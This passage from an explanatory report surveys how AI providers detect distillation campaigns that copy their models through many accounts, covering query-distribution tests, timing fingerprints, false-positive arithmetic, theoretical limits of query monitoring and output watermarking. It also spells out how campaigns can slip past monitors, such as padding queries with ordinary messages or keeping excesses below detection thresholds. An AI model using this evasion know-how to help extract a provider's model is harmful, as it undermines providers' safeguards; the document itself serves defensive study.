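A provider can also examine what an account asks about. In 2019, Juuti and colleagues introduced PRADA, an early detector of this kind. It measured how far each new query was from the most similar earlier one and checked whether these distances followed a bell curve. The distances roughly followed one for honest users' images, but not for the artificial images that copiers used to probe image classifiers.

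On text, the method does about as well as chance. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original procedure to language queries and found that it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers.

Their own test compares a whole window of traffic, 1,500 queries in the main experiments, with an equally large sample of past honest traffic. Software first converts each query into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The test then compares similarities within and between the two groups, as Gao and colleagues did with model answers. Its statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

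MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

The result is close to zero when both groups contain the same kind of traffic. Suppose the average similarity is 0.2 between two honest queries, and also 0.2 between a copier's query and an honest one. Two of the copier's queries have an average similarity of 0.4, because the campaign concentrates on a few subjects. A window with only the copier's queries then scores 0.4 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2.

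The provider sets the threshold for a suspicious score by comparing 1,000 pairs of honest samples and picking the value that only 5% of the pairs' scores exceed. This requires no examples of copying, which is useful because providers rarely have reliable ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 pairings of copiers' queries with honest queries. The copiers' queries were about medical topics, tested reading comprehension or used text derived from Wikipedia. The table shows how often three tests flagged a window, by how much of it came from the copier.

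| Test | Honest windows | 5% from copier | 10% from copier | 25% from copier | All from copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual each query is | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted to text windows | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD's 0.3% false positive rate means about six false alarms in 2,100 honest windows. The rate is well below the 5% used to set the threshold, probably because each window's score is an average over 20 honest samples, which varies less than a single comparison.

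The low detection rate at 5% follows from the formula. If a copier's queries make up a fraction ρ of the window, the expected score is ρ² times the score of a window of only those queries. In the example above, the expected score falls from 0.2 to 0.0005 when the copier's share is 5%. Doubling the window size only halves the random variation between honest windows, so detecting a copier with half the share takes a window with roughly four times as many queries.

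In a separate experiment on five of the pairings, when 10% of the queries came from the copier, the test detected the copying 93.6% of the time with a window of 1,500 queries, but only 4.8% of the time with a window of 100. When at least half of the queries came from the copier, 100 were almost always enough. An account that sends 670 queries for one campaign could therefore provide enough text on its own. An account that sends 56 or 4 could not fill even a 100-query window, so the provider would have to combine accounts. Filling a 1,500-query window takes about 27 accounts that send 56 queries each, or 375 that send 4.

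### What counts as ordinary

The 0.3% figure applies to honest windows that Liu and colleagues drew at random from the same pool of queries as the reference samples. That is a reasonable model of traffic from many customers at once, but a single honest account is not a random sample of all traffic. A veterinary clinic that sends 1,500 questions about drug doses will differ from the average customer about as much as a copier collecting medical answers.

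A fairer comparison would be with other veterinary clinics, or with the clinic's own past queries. Liu and colleagues did something similar for the medical campaign by comparing it with ordinary users' medical conversations, and that campaign was among the easier ones to detect. But the windows of honest traffic still mixed many people's questions, so we don't know how often the test would flag individual specialist customers. A provider would need to measure this before using the test on single accounts.

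The test also requires an honest sample free of copiers' queries. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of the sample with such queries, the test detected a 5% share of copying traffic only 31.0% of the time, down from 59.7%. When they replaced 5% of the sample, the test flagged 62.7% of honest windows, because purely honest traffic now looked unusual compared with the mixed sample. A provider that uses last month's traffic as its honest sample may be including a campaign it hasn't discovered yet. Ordinary traffic also changes over time, so the sample needs updating, and each update risks adding copiers' queries.

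Reliable labels for individual sessions would help with both problems, but no public dataset has them. Lee simulated a provider's traffic instead, including coordinated copying campaigns and several other kinds of abuse. The simulation recorded which sessions were malicious, so Lee could compare a detector's classifications with both the true labels and the incomplete, delayed and sometimes wrong labels that a provider's staff would have.

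The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, and recall is another name for power. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.02 when 2% of sessions are malicious. Lee's detector scored 0.993 against the true labels and 0.313 against the staff's labels.

Incomplete labels can produce such a gap. Suppose a detector flags 100 sessions, all of them malicious, but staff have identified only 30. Its measured precision will be 30%, because the other 70 count as false alarms. A provider's published error rate can therefore be wrong even if the calculation is correct. The 0.993 depends on how Lee chose to simulate copiers and honest customers, so it is not a forecast for real traffic either.

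### Finding the rest of a group from timing

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, reports that a content test from earlier work identified 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts. Khilar tries to find the rest using only two timestamps per request, when the request arrived and when its answer finished.

A campaign typically uses software to decide which account sends the next request. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the full answer, then sends another through a different account. Individual accounts start and stop, but the total number of requests in progress stays near eight. If 40 unrelated people used the accounts, the total would vary much more.

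Khilar measures this with R, the variance of the total number of requests in progress divided by the sum of the individual accounts' variances. If each account is busy 20% of the time, with at most one request in progress, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the sum for 40 accounts is 6.4. For unrelated users, the total also has a variance of about 6.4, so R is about 1. If the program keeps the total so steady that its variance is only 0.64, R falls to 0.1. Other statistics detect other habits, such as moving through the accounts in a fixed order.

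Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the remaining accounts for several kinds of software within 20 minutes. A randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen other account with a probability of 0.92 to 1.00 (the AUC). Khilar tested the method on a live system and on records from a commercial service with up to 3,069 real accounts, and inserted simulated campaigns into those records.

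A high AUC can still leave a lot of work for investigators. If 40 of 3,000 accounts belong to a campaign and the AUC is 0.92, about 240 honest accounts will rank above a typical campaign account, compared with none at an AUC of 1.00. The method also needs some known accounts to start from. A search of the commercial records without them failed to find the inserted groups that rotated between accounts.

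Companies also divide their work among several accounts for ordinary reasons. Khilar included one such company in the experiments because its traffic looks exactly like a campaign's. Khilar writes that timing shows "that accounts share machinery, not why."

### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even a test with a low false positive rate can flag more honest customers than copiers, because honest customers far outnumber copiers. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and its test has a power of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test correctly flags 900 copier accounts and wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 honest ones, so only about 47% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers.

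| False positive rate | Copiers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 900 | 2,997 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

*All rows assume one million accounts, 1,000 copiers and 90% power.*

The second row uses the false positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured. The Mahalanobis test in their comparison was better at detecting small shares, but with a false positive rate of 14.2%, it would flag about 142,000 honest accounts.

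The result also depends on how common copiers are. If 20,000 of the million accounts were copiers, the test with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 18,000 of them and 980 honest accounts, so 95% of the flags would be correct. With only 100 copiers, 8% of the flags would be correct. A provider can only estimate the number of copiers from the campaigns it has found.

Repeated testing increases the share of honest accounts that are wrongly flagged. If a provider tests each account every week at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and the errors are independent from week to week, it will flag about 14% of honest accounts at least once within a year.

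Linking accounts can improve these odds a great deal. Say half of the copiers share a payment card with an account already known to belong to a campaign, while only 1% of honest customers do. Among the 1,899 flagged accounts, 450 copiers and about ten honest customers will share such a card, so 98% of those remaining are copiers. The provider loses half of the copiers it had flagged but has much better grounds for acting against the rest.

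That calculation treats the two kinds of evidence as independent, which they may not be. An honest company that sends thousands of similar requests is more likely than most customers both to be flagged and to pay for several accounts with one card. If 20% of the wrongly flagged accounts shared a card with a known campaign account, perhaps because they had bought access through the same reseller, about 200 honest accounts would remain flagged and the share of correct flags would fall to 69%.

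### Requests or accounts

In October 2026, Anthropic stated a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for its safeguards against distillation. The number matches the example above but appears to have a different unit. The Straits Times quotes the rate without saying what it is a percentage of. CNN Chile reports that the filters may block legitimate requests in less than 0.1% of cases, and that Anthropic charges for blocked requests in areas where the rate is that low. Both details suggest a rate per request. Neither outlet gives a rate for wrongly banned accounts.

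A low false positive rate per request can produce a high one per account, because accounts send many requests. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests at a false positive rate of 0.1% per request will have one blocked on average. If a provider banned every account after its first blocked request, it would ban about 63% of the honest customers who sent that many.

A provider could wait until an account has six blocked requests out of 1,000 before flagging it. This would wrongly flag about 0.06% of honest accounts and still catch a copier who triggers the filter on 1% of requests about 93% of the time. But a campaign account that sends only 56 requests has a 57% chance of never triggering the filter, even at the same 1% rate.

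The calculation also assumes that the filter's mistakes fall randomly on honest customers, but they may be concentrated on a few, because an application often sends the same instructions with every request. For example, a tutoring service might ask the model to show its reasoning each time. If the filter mistakes this instruction for an extraction attempt, it may block all of the service's requests. In an extreme case, a rate of 0.1% per request could mean that 0.1% of customers can't use the model at all, and waiting for six blocked requests wouldn't protect them.

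The number of bans is also inconclusive. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and Khilar quotes the company saying it often does so "in less than two hours". Fast bans limit how much a copier can collect but leave little time to look for other evidence.

A provider can limit the harm from mistakes by checking flagged accounts before banning them. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs such as unauthorized resale, and ban them if they fail. In the example with one million accounts, 999 honest customers would then face an identity check instead of an immediate ban. Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for users who persist after being blocked, according to CNN Chile. Persistence can help distinguish copiers from honest customers, who might trigger the filter by accident but are unlikely to try thousands of ways around it. One company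 tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, before using the successful ones in a larger campaign.

### The monitoring advice from US agencies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behavior, and named three usage patterns to monitor (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations behind the advice (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

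One pattern is the ratio of subscriptions to usage. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A single-user subscription that is active 22 hours a day is probably shared, although it could belong to one person running automated software.

Another signal is maximum usage from a new account. Customers often start with a few trial requests, while a replacement account in a campaign can take over a full workload immediately. An honest company that has just switched from another provider would do the same, so this signal needs supporting evidence. The agencies also recommend watching for throughput on the scale of a large enterprise, which is most suspicious from accounts that supposedly belong to individuals.

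All three patterns are easiest to see when each account sends many requests, as Alibaba's did on the peak day. Accounts averaging 56 requests in ten days would hardly stand out on any of them. For campaigns that send fewer requests per account, the agencies' recommendation to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers seems more promising. Ten suspicious accounts at each of five companies may look unimportant until the companies discover that the same operator controls all 50.

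The agencies also advise subtly altering the responses sent to suspected copying attempts. At the error rates in the earlier example, if a provider did this after a single flag, more than half of the affected accounts would belong to honest customers.

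## What limits detection when many accounts look ordinary

Payment cards, network addresses and timing can expose a campaign only if its accounts share something. If they share nothing that the provider can see, and each sends no more queries than an ordinary customer, the provider has only the text of the queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines how much a provider can learn from that text, using four mathematical results and an experiment on real conversations. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, who describes the mathematics as standard arguments applied to a new problem.

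The main difficulty is that ordinary users can look coordinated too. When homework is due, hundreds of students may ask about the same ten problems, and a company's software may send one template from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most unusual group of accounts will find one every week, whether or not anyone is distilling the model. To keep false alarms rare, it has to let nearly all of these groups pass, so it can catch only a distillation campaign that looks more unusual than they do.

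### Ordinary groups set the threshold

Suppose some ordinary group's queries have exactly the same distribution as a campaign's, and such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks. Khilar proves that any test with a false positive rate of at most α has power at most α/π.

Suppose α is 1% and π is 10%. Out of 1,000 weeks without copying, about 100 contain such a group, and the test can raise at most ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 100 weeks, the test flags only 10% of them. A week with the campaign looks exactly like one of these weeks, so the test can't flag it more than 10% of the time. If such a group appears in half of all weeks, the limit is 2%.

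This limit holds for every test of the queries. It assumes that the match is exact, including how queries on different accounts relate to each other, and that the group appears independently of the rest of the week's traffic. If π is no larger than α, there is no limit, because such groups are rare enough that the test can flag all of them. The limit also does not apply to evidence other than the queries. To do better, a provider has to find something that differs between campaigns and ordinary groups.

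Detection also gets harder as the number of ordinary groups that resemble a campaign grows. Suppose the monitor gives each group a score, the scores are independent, and the number of groups per week follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of unrelated events) with an average of ν. To keep the false positive rate at α, the monitor needs a threshold that only about α/ν of ordinary groups exceed. With α at 1%, a campaign has to outscore 99% of ordinary groups if there is one group a week, and 99.99% if there are 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean score.

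In a simulation with 100 accounts, adding one tight cluster of ordinary users cut the power of one set of tests from 100% to zero. Real traffic fit the formula less well. When Khilar pooled real users into populations of 250 to 10,000 accounts, the threshold for the paper's main score stayed about the same. This contradicts the assumption that groups are independent, so the formula is only a qualitative guide.

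### Small differences take longer to detect

If a campaign's traffic differs from ordinary traffic at all, it becomes easier to detect as more weeks of data accumulate. Wald's sequential test applies here with weeks in place of answers, so the best test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the false positive rate and D is the KL divergence between the distributions of the weekly score with and without the campaign. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5 and about 92 weeks if D is 0.05.

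This calculation assumes that the weekly scores are independent, that the campaign continues unchanged, and that the provider knows both distributions. No provider knows the distribution of scores from an undiscovered campaign, so Khilar also uses a practical version, called a conformal test martingale, that only ranks each week's score against past scores. It converts each rank into a number that measures evidence, multiplies these numbers from week to week, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is then at most 1%.

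The ranking limits how much a single week can contribute. With 320 past scores to compare against, the most extreme rank possible has a p-value of 1/321, which multiplies the running product by about 9.4. Two such weeks give a product of about 89, which is too low to raise the alarm, so even an obvious campaign runs for three weeks before it is detected. A provider could react sooner by raising an alarm whenever one week's score exceeds a 1% threshold. But in later traffic without any campaign, this simpler rule raised at least one false alarm within 16 weeks about a quarter of the time.

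### The square-root law

The last of the four results concerns individual queries. Suppose a copier wants answers about math, and a share p of ordinary users' queries are about math. If the campaign's share is c, which is larger than p, each of its queries provides on average at least

d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − p)]

of evidence against it. The minimum applies when the campaign's math queries look just like ordinary users' math queries, and its other queries look like ordinary users' other queries. Only the proportion gives the campaign away. When c is close to p, d is about (c − p)²/[2p(1 − p)].

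Out of n queries, the campaign sends m = n(c − p) more math queries than ordinary users would. Detection takes a total of about ln(1/α) in evidence, and setting nd equal to this gives

m ≈ √[2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)].

In Khilar's example, math makes up 1.48% of ordinary queries, and the campaign sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in total. Ordinary users would send about 291 math queries among that many. At a false positive rate of 1%, m, the number of math queries beyond those 291, is about 51, so the campaign collects about 342 useful answers.

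The square root comes from chance variation. The number of math queries among 19,680 ordinary queries has a standard deviation of about 17, so 51 extra math queries are about three standard deviations. An ideal sequential monitor needs about twelve weeks on average to detect that excess, and a single test at the end of that period would detect it about three quarters of the time. Detection therefore becomes likely at about 51 extra queries, though a smaller excess can also be detected.

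Because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the traffic, four times as many queries allow only twice the excess, about 103. A hundred times as many allow about 514, so the excess falls from 0.26% of the traffic to 0.026%. The copier also gets answers to the math queries it sends at the ordinary rate, and their content can't reveal the campaign. But at that rate, each useful answer takes about 68 queries.

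These figures assume an unusually well-informed monitor that knows which accounts to watch. For a monitor that doesn't, Khilar counts accounts instead of queries. In the data behind the example, about 0.25% of accounts asked mainly about math, which would be 250 out of 100,000. If the monitor can recognize such accounts but can't tell which are genuine, then over twelve weeks it would start to notice the excess at about 14 additional accounts.

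Both calculations also assume that the provider knows the ordinary share exactly, which is probably their weakest point. Suppose that math makes up anywhere from 1.4% to 1.6% of ordinary queries, depending on the school calendar. A campaign that raises math's share from 1.48% to 1.6% then looks like a busy school term, no matter how long the provider waits. That increase is about 24 extra queries out of 19,680, or about 2,400 out of 1,968,000. The excess that can go undetected this way grows in proportion to traffic, so in a very large campaign, uncertainty about the baseline matters more than chance variation.

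### The experiment on real conversations

Khilar tested these ideas on WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each network address as an account. The development data contained about one million messages from about 98,000 addresses, and its last 24 weeks were used for testing. Khilar adjusted the detectors repeatedly after seeing results on these weeks, which tends to inflate the results. Khilar therefore ran the final detectors once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks that had not been used to design them.

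The simulated campaigns had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, similar to a typical active user. Plain campaigns used math problems from a public training dataset. In padded campaigns, half the queries were ordinary users' messages.

The most robust detector, hollowed selection, measures how far each account's mix of topics departs from the average of the previous month's traffic, and toward which topics. A student who asks only about chemistry departs further than any one of fifty accounts that each spend half their queries on math, but those fifty all depart toward math.

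The basic detector, the two-scale test, gives long arrows more weight, so it often picks out people like the chemistry student. A second version, hollowed selection, gives all arrows the same length and looks for accounts whose arrows point in similar directions. A third, multi-outlier selection, examines up to 20 groups each week and keeps the highest score. All three compare the selected group's score with scores from past weeks.

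| Campaign | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection | Student's gain from 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems from a dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% | 10.4 points |
| Half math problems, half ordinary messages | 0% | 57% | 0% | 7.6 points |
| Ordinary messages, half of them about math | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2.2 points |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | — |

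*Detection rates are for the 17 later weeks, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The last column is the improvement on GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems.*

The 57% detection rate for padded campaigns depends on the setup. It was as low as 50% with other random draws of the same campaign. It rose to 89% with different software for comparing topics, and to 96% when the detector used each week's whole population instead of a sample. The detector caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks across all setups.

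Some results from the development weeks also proved too optimistic in the later weeks. The two-scale test had detected padded campaigns 21% of the time, and multi-outlier selection had detected 36% to 42% of them, but both figures fell to zero. One reason may be that ordinary users had become more coordinated. Coordination rose from 1.14 to 2.22 on Khilar's measure, in which unrelated accounts would score 1. A provider would have to keep measuring coordination on its own traffic.

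Older methods did worse. Tests that examine one account at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns. The MMD test by Liu and colleagues caught 60% of the plain math campaigns in the development weeks, but it raised false alarms in 11.6% of windows, against a target of 1%. Liu and colleagues had measured a false alarm rate of 0.3% using randomly drawn honest windows, whereas Khilar compared each week with earlier weeks, as a provider would have to.

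### Why 960 quiet windows count as 24

In the development weeks, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 windows without a campaign. If the windows are independent and the true false positive rate is r, the probability of seeing no alarms is (1 − r)⁹⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, so the usual 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.3%.

But the windows aren't independent, because 40 came from each of 24 weeks, and windows from the same week contain many of the same users reacting to the same events. If exam season triggers an alarm in one window, it will probably trigger alarms in others from that week. In the extreme case, where all 40 windows from a week always agree, there are only 24 independent observations. Then (1 − r)²⁴ falls to 5% when r is about 12%, which is the limit Khilar reports.

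The true rate could be far below the cautious limit of 12%, but the later weeks suggest that the caution is justified. About 1.9% of windows had false alarms, all in only two or three of the 17 weeks. If errors had been independent and each week had 40 windows as before, about nine weeks would have had at least one false alarm.

Dividing each week into more windows would not have helped. By the same reasoning, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 consecutive weeks without an alarm, or almost six years. Someone judging a provider's stated error rate should therefore ask how many independent weeks or customers it is based on.

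A provider also needs whole past weeks of traffic to set the alarm threshold, because shuffling accounts between weeks would break up the homework groups and shared templates that the threshold has to allow for. In a simulation with strong clusters among ordinary accounts, thresholds based on shuffled accounts gave false positive rates of 31% for one test and 100% for another. Using whole past periods brought the rate down to 0.6%.

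### What the undetected campaigns gained

A campaign that avoids detection may still fail to teach the student much. Khilar measured this by training a small student model, SmolLM2-360M, on the question-and-answer pairs that each campaign would have collected. Before training, the student solved only 3.5% of GSM8K problems.

With 3,000 queries, a plain campaign raised its score by 10.4 points. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector gained 4.4 points, or 42% as much. It used math problems rewritten to resemble users' messages, but few were convincing, so it relied on the equivalent of only 151 different problems. A more capable model might have written better ones, so other copiers might exceed 42%.

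The 4.4-point figure is also based on only 400 test problems, so it represents about 18 problems, averaged over two training runs. The answers came from datasets and logs instead of a live teacher.

It doesn't apply to students that already have the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which solved about a third of the problems before training, gained 9.8 points from 100 math queries and gained no more from 900. Padding made no measurable difference. Khilar concludes that such students mainly learn the expected answer format, which is consistent with Muennighoff and colleagues' suggestion that a few examples activate an existing ability. The twelve-week campaign in the square-root example collects about 342 math answers, more than three times what this student needed. The law protects a provider much better against a copier who needs thousands of examples.

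Even a successful detection can come late. Hollowed selection usually detected plain campaigns in their first week, but the answers from that week were already enough for a gain of about 8.8 points.

### Where the monitor failed

The monitor detects groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever the reason, so it also flagged ordinary benchmarking. A company choosing a model might run GSM8K from ten accounts, for example, which produces coordinated math queries. Hollowed selection flagged such benchmark runs in all of the later weeks when they came from ten accounts, and in 34% of those weeks when they came from three. The two-scale test flagged both the ten-account and the three-account runs in almost 90% of weeks.

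The 1.9% false positive rate excludes these tests because Khilar measured it in weeks without them. A large provider probably has customers running benchmarks every week. In practice, the α/π limit means that the provider can either investigate each alarm or raise the threshold until these customers pass, which will also let similar campaigns pass.

A more serious problem is that real campaigns may be a much smaller share of traffic than in the main experiment, where colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window. Fifty accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, no detector had both an acceptable false positive rate and useful power.

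In the two-scale test, Khilar kept the campaign the same and added ordinary accounts. Khilar set the thresholds on the test data itself, which a real provider couldn't do.

| Accounts in the population | Share that belongs to the campaign | Power of the two-scale test |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

When Khilar scored the campaign's actual accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the test failed because it selected the wrong accounts. A population of 10,000 contains about 10¹³⁵ groups of 50, too many for a monitor to check, and a shortcut that works in a small population may select groups of ordinary users in a large one. Multi-outlier selection largely solved this problem for plain campaigns when it used the same kind of threshold. But with thresholds that a provider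 could set, its false positive rate was at least 5% in large populations.

Account data would help greatly. If another method had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, comparing their topics with those of all other accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. That result also used favorable thresholds and assumed a known campaign size, but it suggests that query text is more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one.

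Relays such as the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot may be the hardest to detect, because they pass on real users' questions, which are plentiful. If each account's traffic has the same distribution as an ordinary customer's, no test of the queries can separate them. The distributions may differ, though, because an account that carries many people's requests could switch between subjects in a way that one person wouldn't. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

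Like the MMD test, all these detectors work worse when the reference traffic contains copying. When the calibration weeks already contained the campaign's traffic, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detectors' rates fell almost to zero. A long history doesn't solve this, because the highest 1% of past scores set the 1% threshold. Once more than 1% of past windows contain a campaign, those windows can determine the threshold. Khilar recommends keeping an older, unchanged set of reference weeks alongside the current one.

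A provider can avoid relying on past traffic by slowing down a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether activity on other accounts rises in those weeks. Because the weeks are random, chance alone determines how often unrelated accounts would appear to react. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the suspected group. It also slowed down innocent customers and, in 82% to 98% of runs, flagged honest teams that moved their work the same way. In work on request timing, Khilar proposes a milder version in which the provider delays the end of some answers by a fraction of a second and checks whether the next requests on other accounts start later.

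### Patterns that no efficient monitor can recognize

The formula ln(1/α)/D does not include the time needed to find the evidence in the data, and a real monitor may be unable to find it in a reasonable amount of time. Similarly, an encrypted message contains everything the sender wrote, but nobody can feasibly read it without the key.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, ask whether someone could learn a function by choosing queries while an observer who sees every query and answer learns almost nothing. They require that the observer gain no more than it would from randomly chosen examples, meaning that an efficient program with only random examples can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one.

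Their constructions rely on a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise, or LPN. The task is to find a secret list of positions in a string of bits. For each random string, you learn whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If the secret positions are the first and third, the string 1011 has two ones there, so the answer is "even". If all the answers are correct, standard algebra finds the positions quickly. If some are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient method for long strings, and LPN assumes that none exists.

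Under versions of this assumption, Canetti and Karchmer built covert learning methods for three tasks. The first is learning noisy parity functions like the one just described. The second is finding a function's strong correlations with parities of a few bits, known as its low-degree Fourier coefficients. The third is learning polynomial-size decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The methods for the last two require the stronger assumption that LPN remains hard even for programs that run in subexponential time, which is far longer than polynomial time. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to quantum data.

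*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), by Karchmer, turns this into an impossibility result for query monitoring. It considers defenses that try to detect copying from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and stops them from reconstructing the model. Karchmer proves that, under the stronger LPN assumption, no efficient defense of this kind that meets a basic form of completeness can be sound for all models that a polynomial-size decision tree can represent.

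Karchmer's result describes a different obstacle from the α/π limit. Under the α/π limit, the campaign's queries have the same distribution as an ordinary group's, so they contain no evidence of the campaign. In Karchmer's result, the distributions can differ, and a monitor with unlimited computing power could separate them, but an efficient monitor can't, even with many more queries.

The result concerns functions of bit strings, which are very different from language models, and the main constructions assume that ordinary inputs are uniformly random. A covert learner's queries then look like random bits, which would be normal for such a function but very strange to send to a chatbot. Karchmer extended the method to some other input distributions, but only for functions that depend on very few of their input bits. Nobody has shown that a language model's behavior resembles a small decision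 tree. The theorem also describes what happens as inputs grow, so it doesn't give a number of queries or accounts for a particular service.

It rules out a general proof that watching queries protects every model in this class. Monitoring can still help against the campaigns that companies have reported, which probably don't use anything like these constructions. Covert learning is meaningful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen ones. A student model, by contrast, can learn from ordinary examples if enough of them involve the skill the copier wants. In Khilar's experiment, the undetected campaigns gained less because they had too few useful examples that also looked ordinary.

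## Marking outputs so that a student can be recognised

A provider that can't identify a copier's accounts can mark the outputs it sends to everyone. A watermark makes the teacher slightly favor some tokens, and a student trained on watermarked text learns a weaker form of the same bias. The provider can then test the student for this bias, no matter which accounts collected the text.

Marking also helps because auditors usually don't know how a model would behave if it hadn't been distilled. The provider picks the favored tokens at random and keeps the choice secret, so a model that never trained on marked text should produce them only as often as chance predicts. The auditor can calculate that rate instead of estimating it from other models.

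### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list watermark in 2023. Before each token, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, and uses the result to randomly select a fixed share of the vocabulary as "green". It then adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token, and the teacher picks its next token as usual. For example, "is" and "looks" might be green after "the weather", but not "was". The green list after "this weather" would be unrelated to this one.

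*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used a green share of 25%, windows of two tokens and δ = 3. Adding 3 to the logit of every green token multiplies the odds of choosing a green one by e³, or about 20. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, that probability rises to about 87%. But if the teacher gives 99.9% probability to a token that isn't green, the probability of a green one rises only from 0.1% to 2%.

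Predictable text, such as code, carries little of the watermark. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite existing programs while adding a watermark. About 90% of the largest model's programs still worked, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the detector recognized essentially none of them.

With the key, the provider can reconstruct the green lists and count the green tokens in any text. Under the 2024 settings, about 100 tokens of the teacher's ordinary prose were enough for a p-value of one in a million, but testing a student takes much more text. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes that the evidence grows exponentially with length.

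### Counting green tokens in a student

A student learns the bias separately for each window. Learning which tokens are favoured after "the weather" does not help it learn the green list after "my umbrella". The bias is therefore strongest in contexts that occurred in the marked training text and absent from most others, so it is much weaker when averaged over all of the student's writing.

Suppose the auditor scores N tokens and K of them are green. If the suspect is innocent and the expected green share is γ, K follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a weighted coin. The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which K exceeds its expected value:

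z = (K − γN) / √[Nγ(1 − γ)].

A p-value of 0.00001 requires a z of about 4.26. With γ = 25% and N = 8,500, an innocent model produces 2,125 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 40, so the auditor needs about 2,295 green tokens, or 27% of the total. A student with a green share of 27% therefore reaches the threshold in about half of trials. At 26%, the excess over γ is half as large, so the auditor needs four times as many tokens, about 34,000.

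| Student's green share | Tokens to reach p = 0.00001 in half of trials | Tokens to reach it in 95% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,400 | 2,700 |
| 27% | 8,500 | 16,600 |
| 26% | 34,000 | 66,000 |
| 25.5% | 136,000 | 263,000 |

*The expected green share for an innocent model is 25%. The figures are rounded and use the bell-curve approximation.*

At 100 tokens per answer, 8,500 tokens would be only 85 answers, but not every token counts.

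### Why repeated contexts have to go

The calculation assumes that each scored token is an independent trial, but repeated phrases violate this assumption. If "result" is green after "as a", it is green every time. Suppose an innocent model writes "as a result" 300 times in 8,500 tokens. That contributes 300 green tokens instead of the 75 expected by chance, which raises the average total to 2,350, more than enough for a false accusation. The auditor should therefore count each combination of window and next token only once.

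Copying from the prompt causes a similar problem. If the auditor asks a suspect to summarize a marked recipe, the summary will repeat some of the recipe's phrases, including green tokens. The auditor therefore has to skip any token whose window already appeared in the marked text in the prompt.

Without this second rule, the test can wrongly flag a student that never trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues tested such a student through an API using only the first rule, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. With both rules it was 0.42, close to the average of 0.5 that a valid test gives for such models.

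### How little marked text is enough

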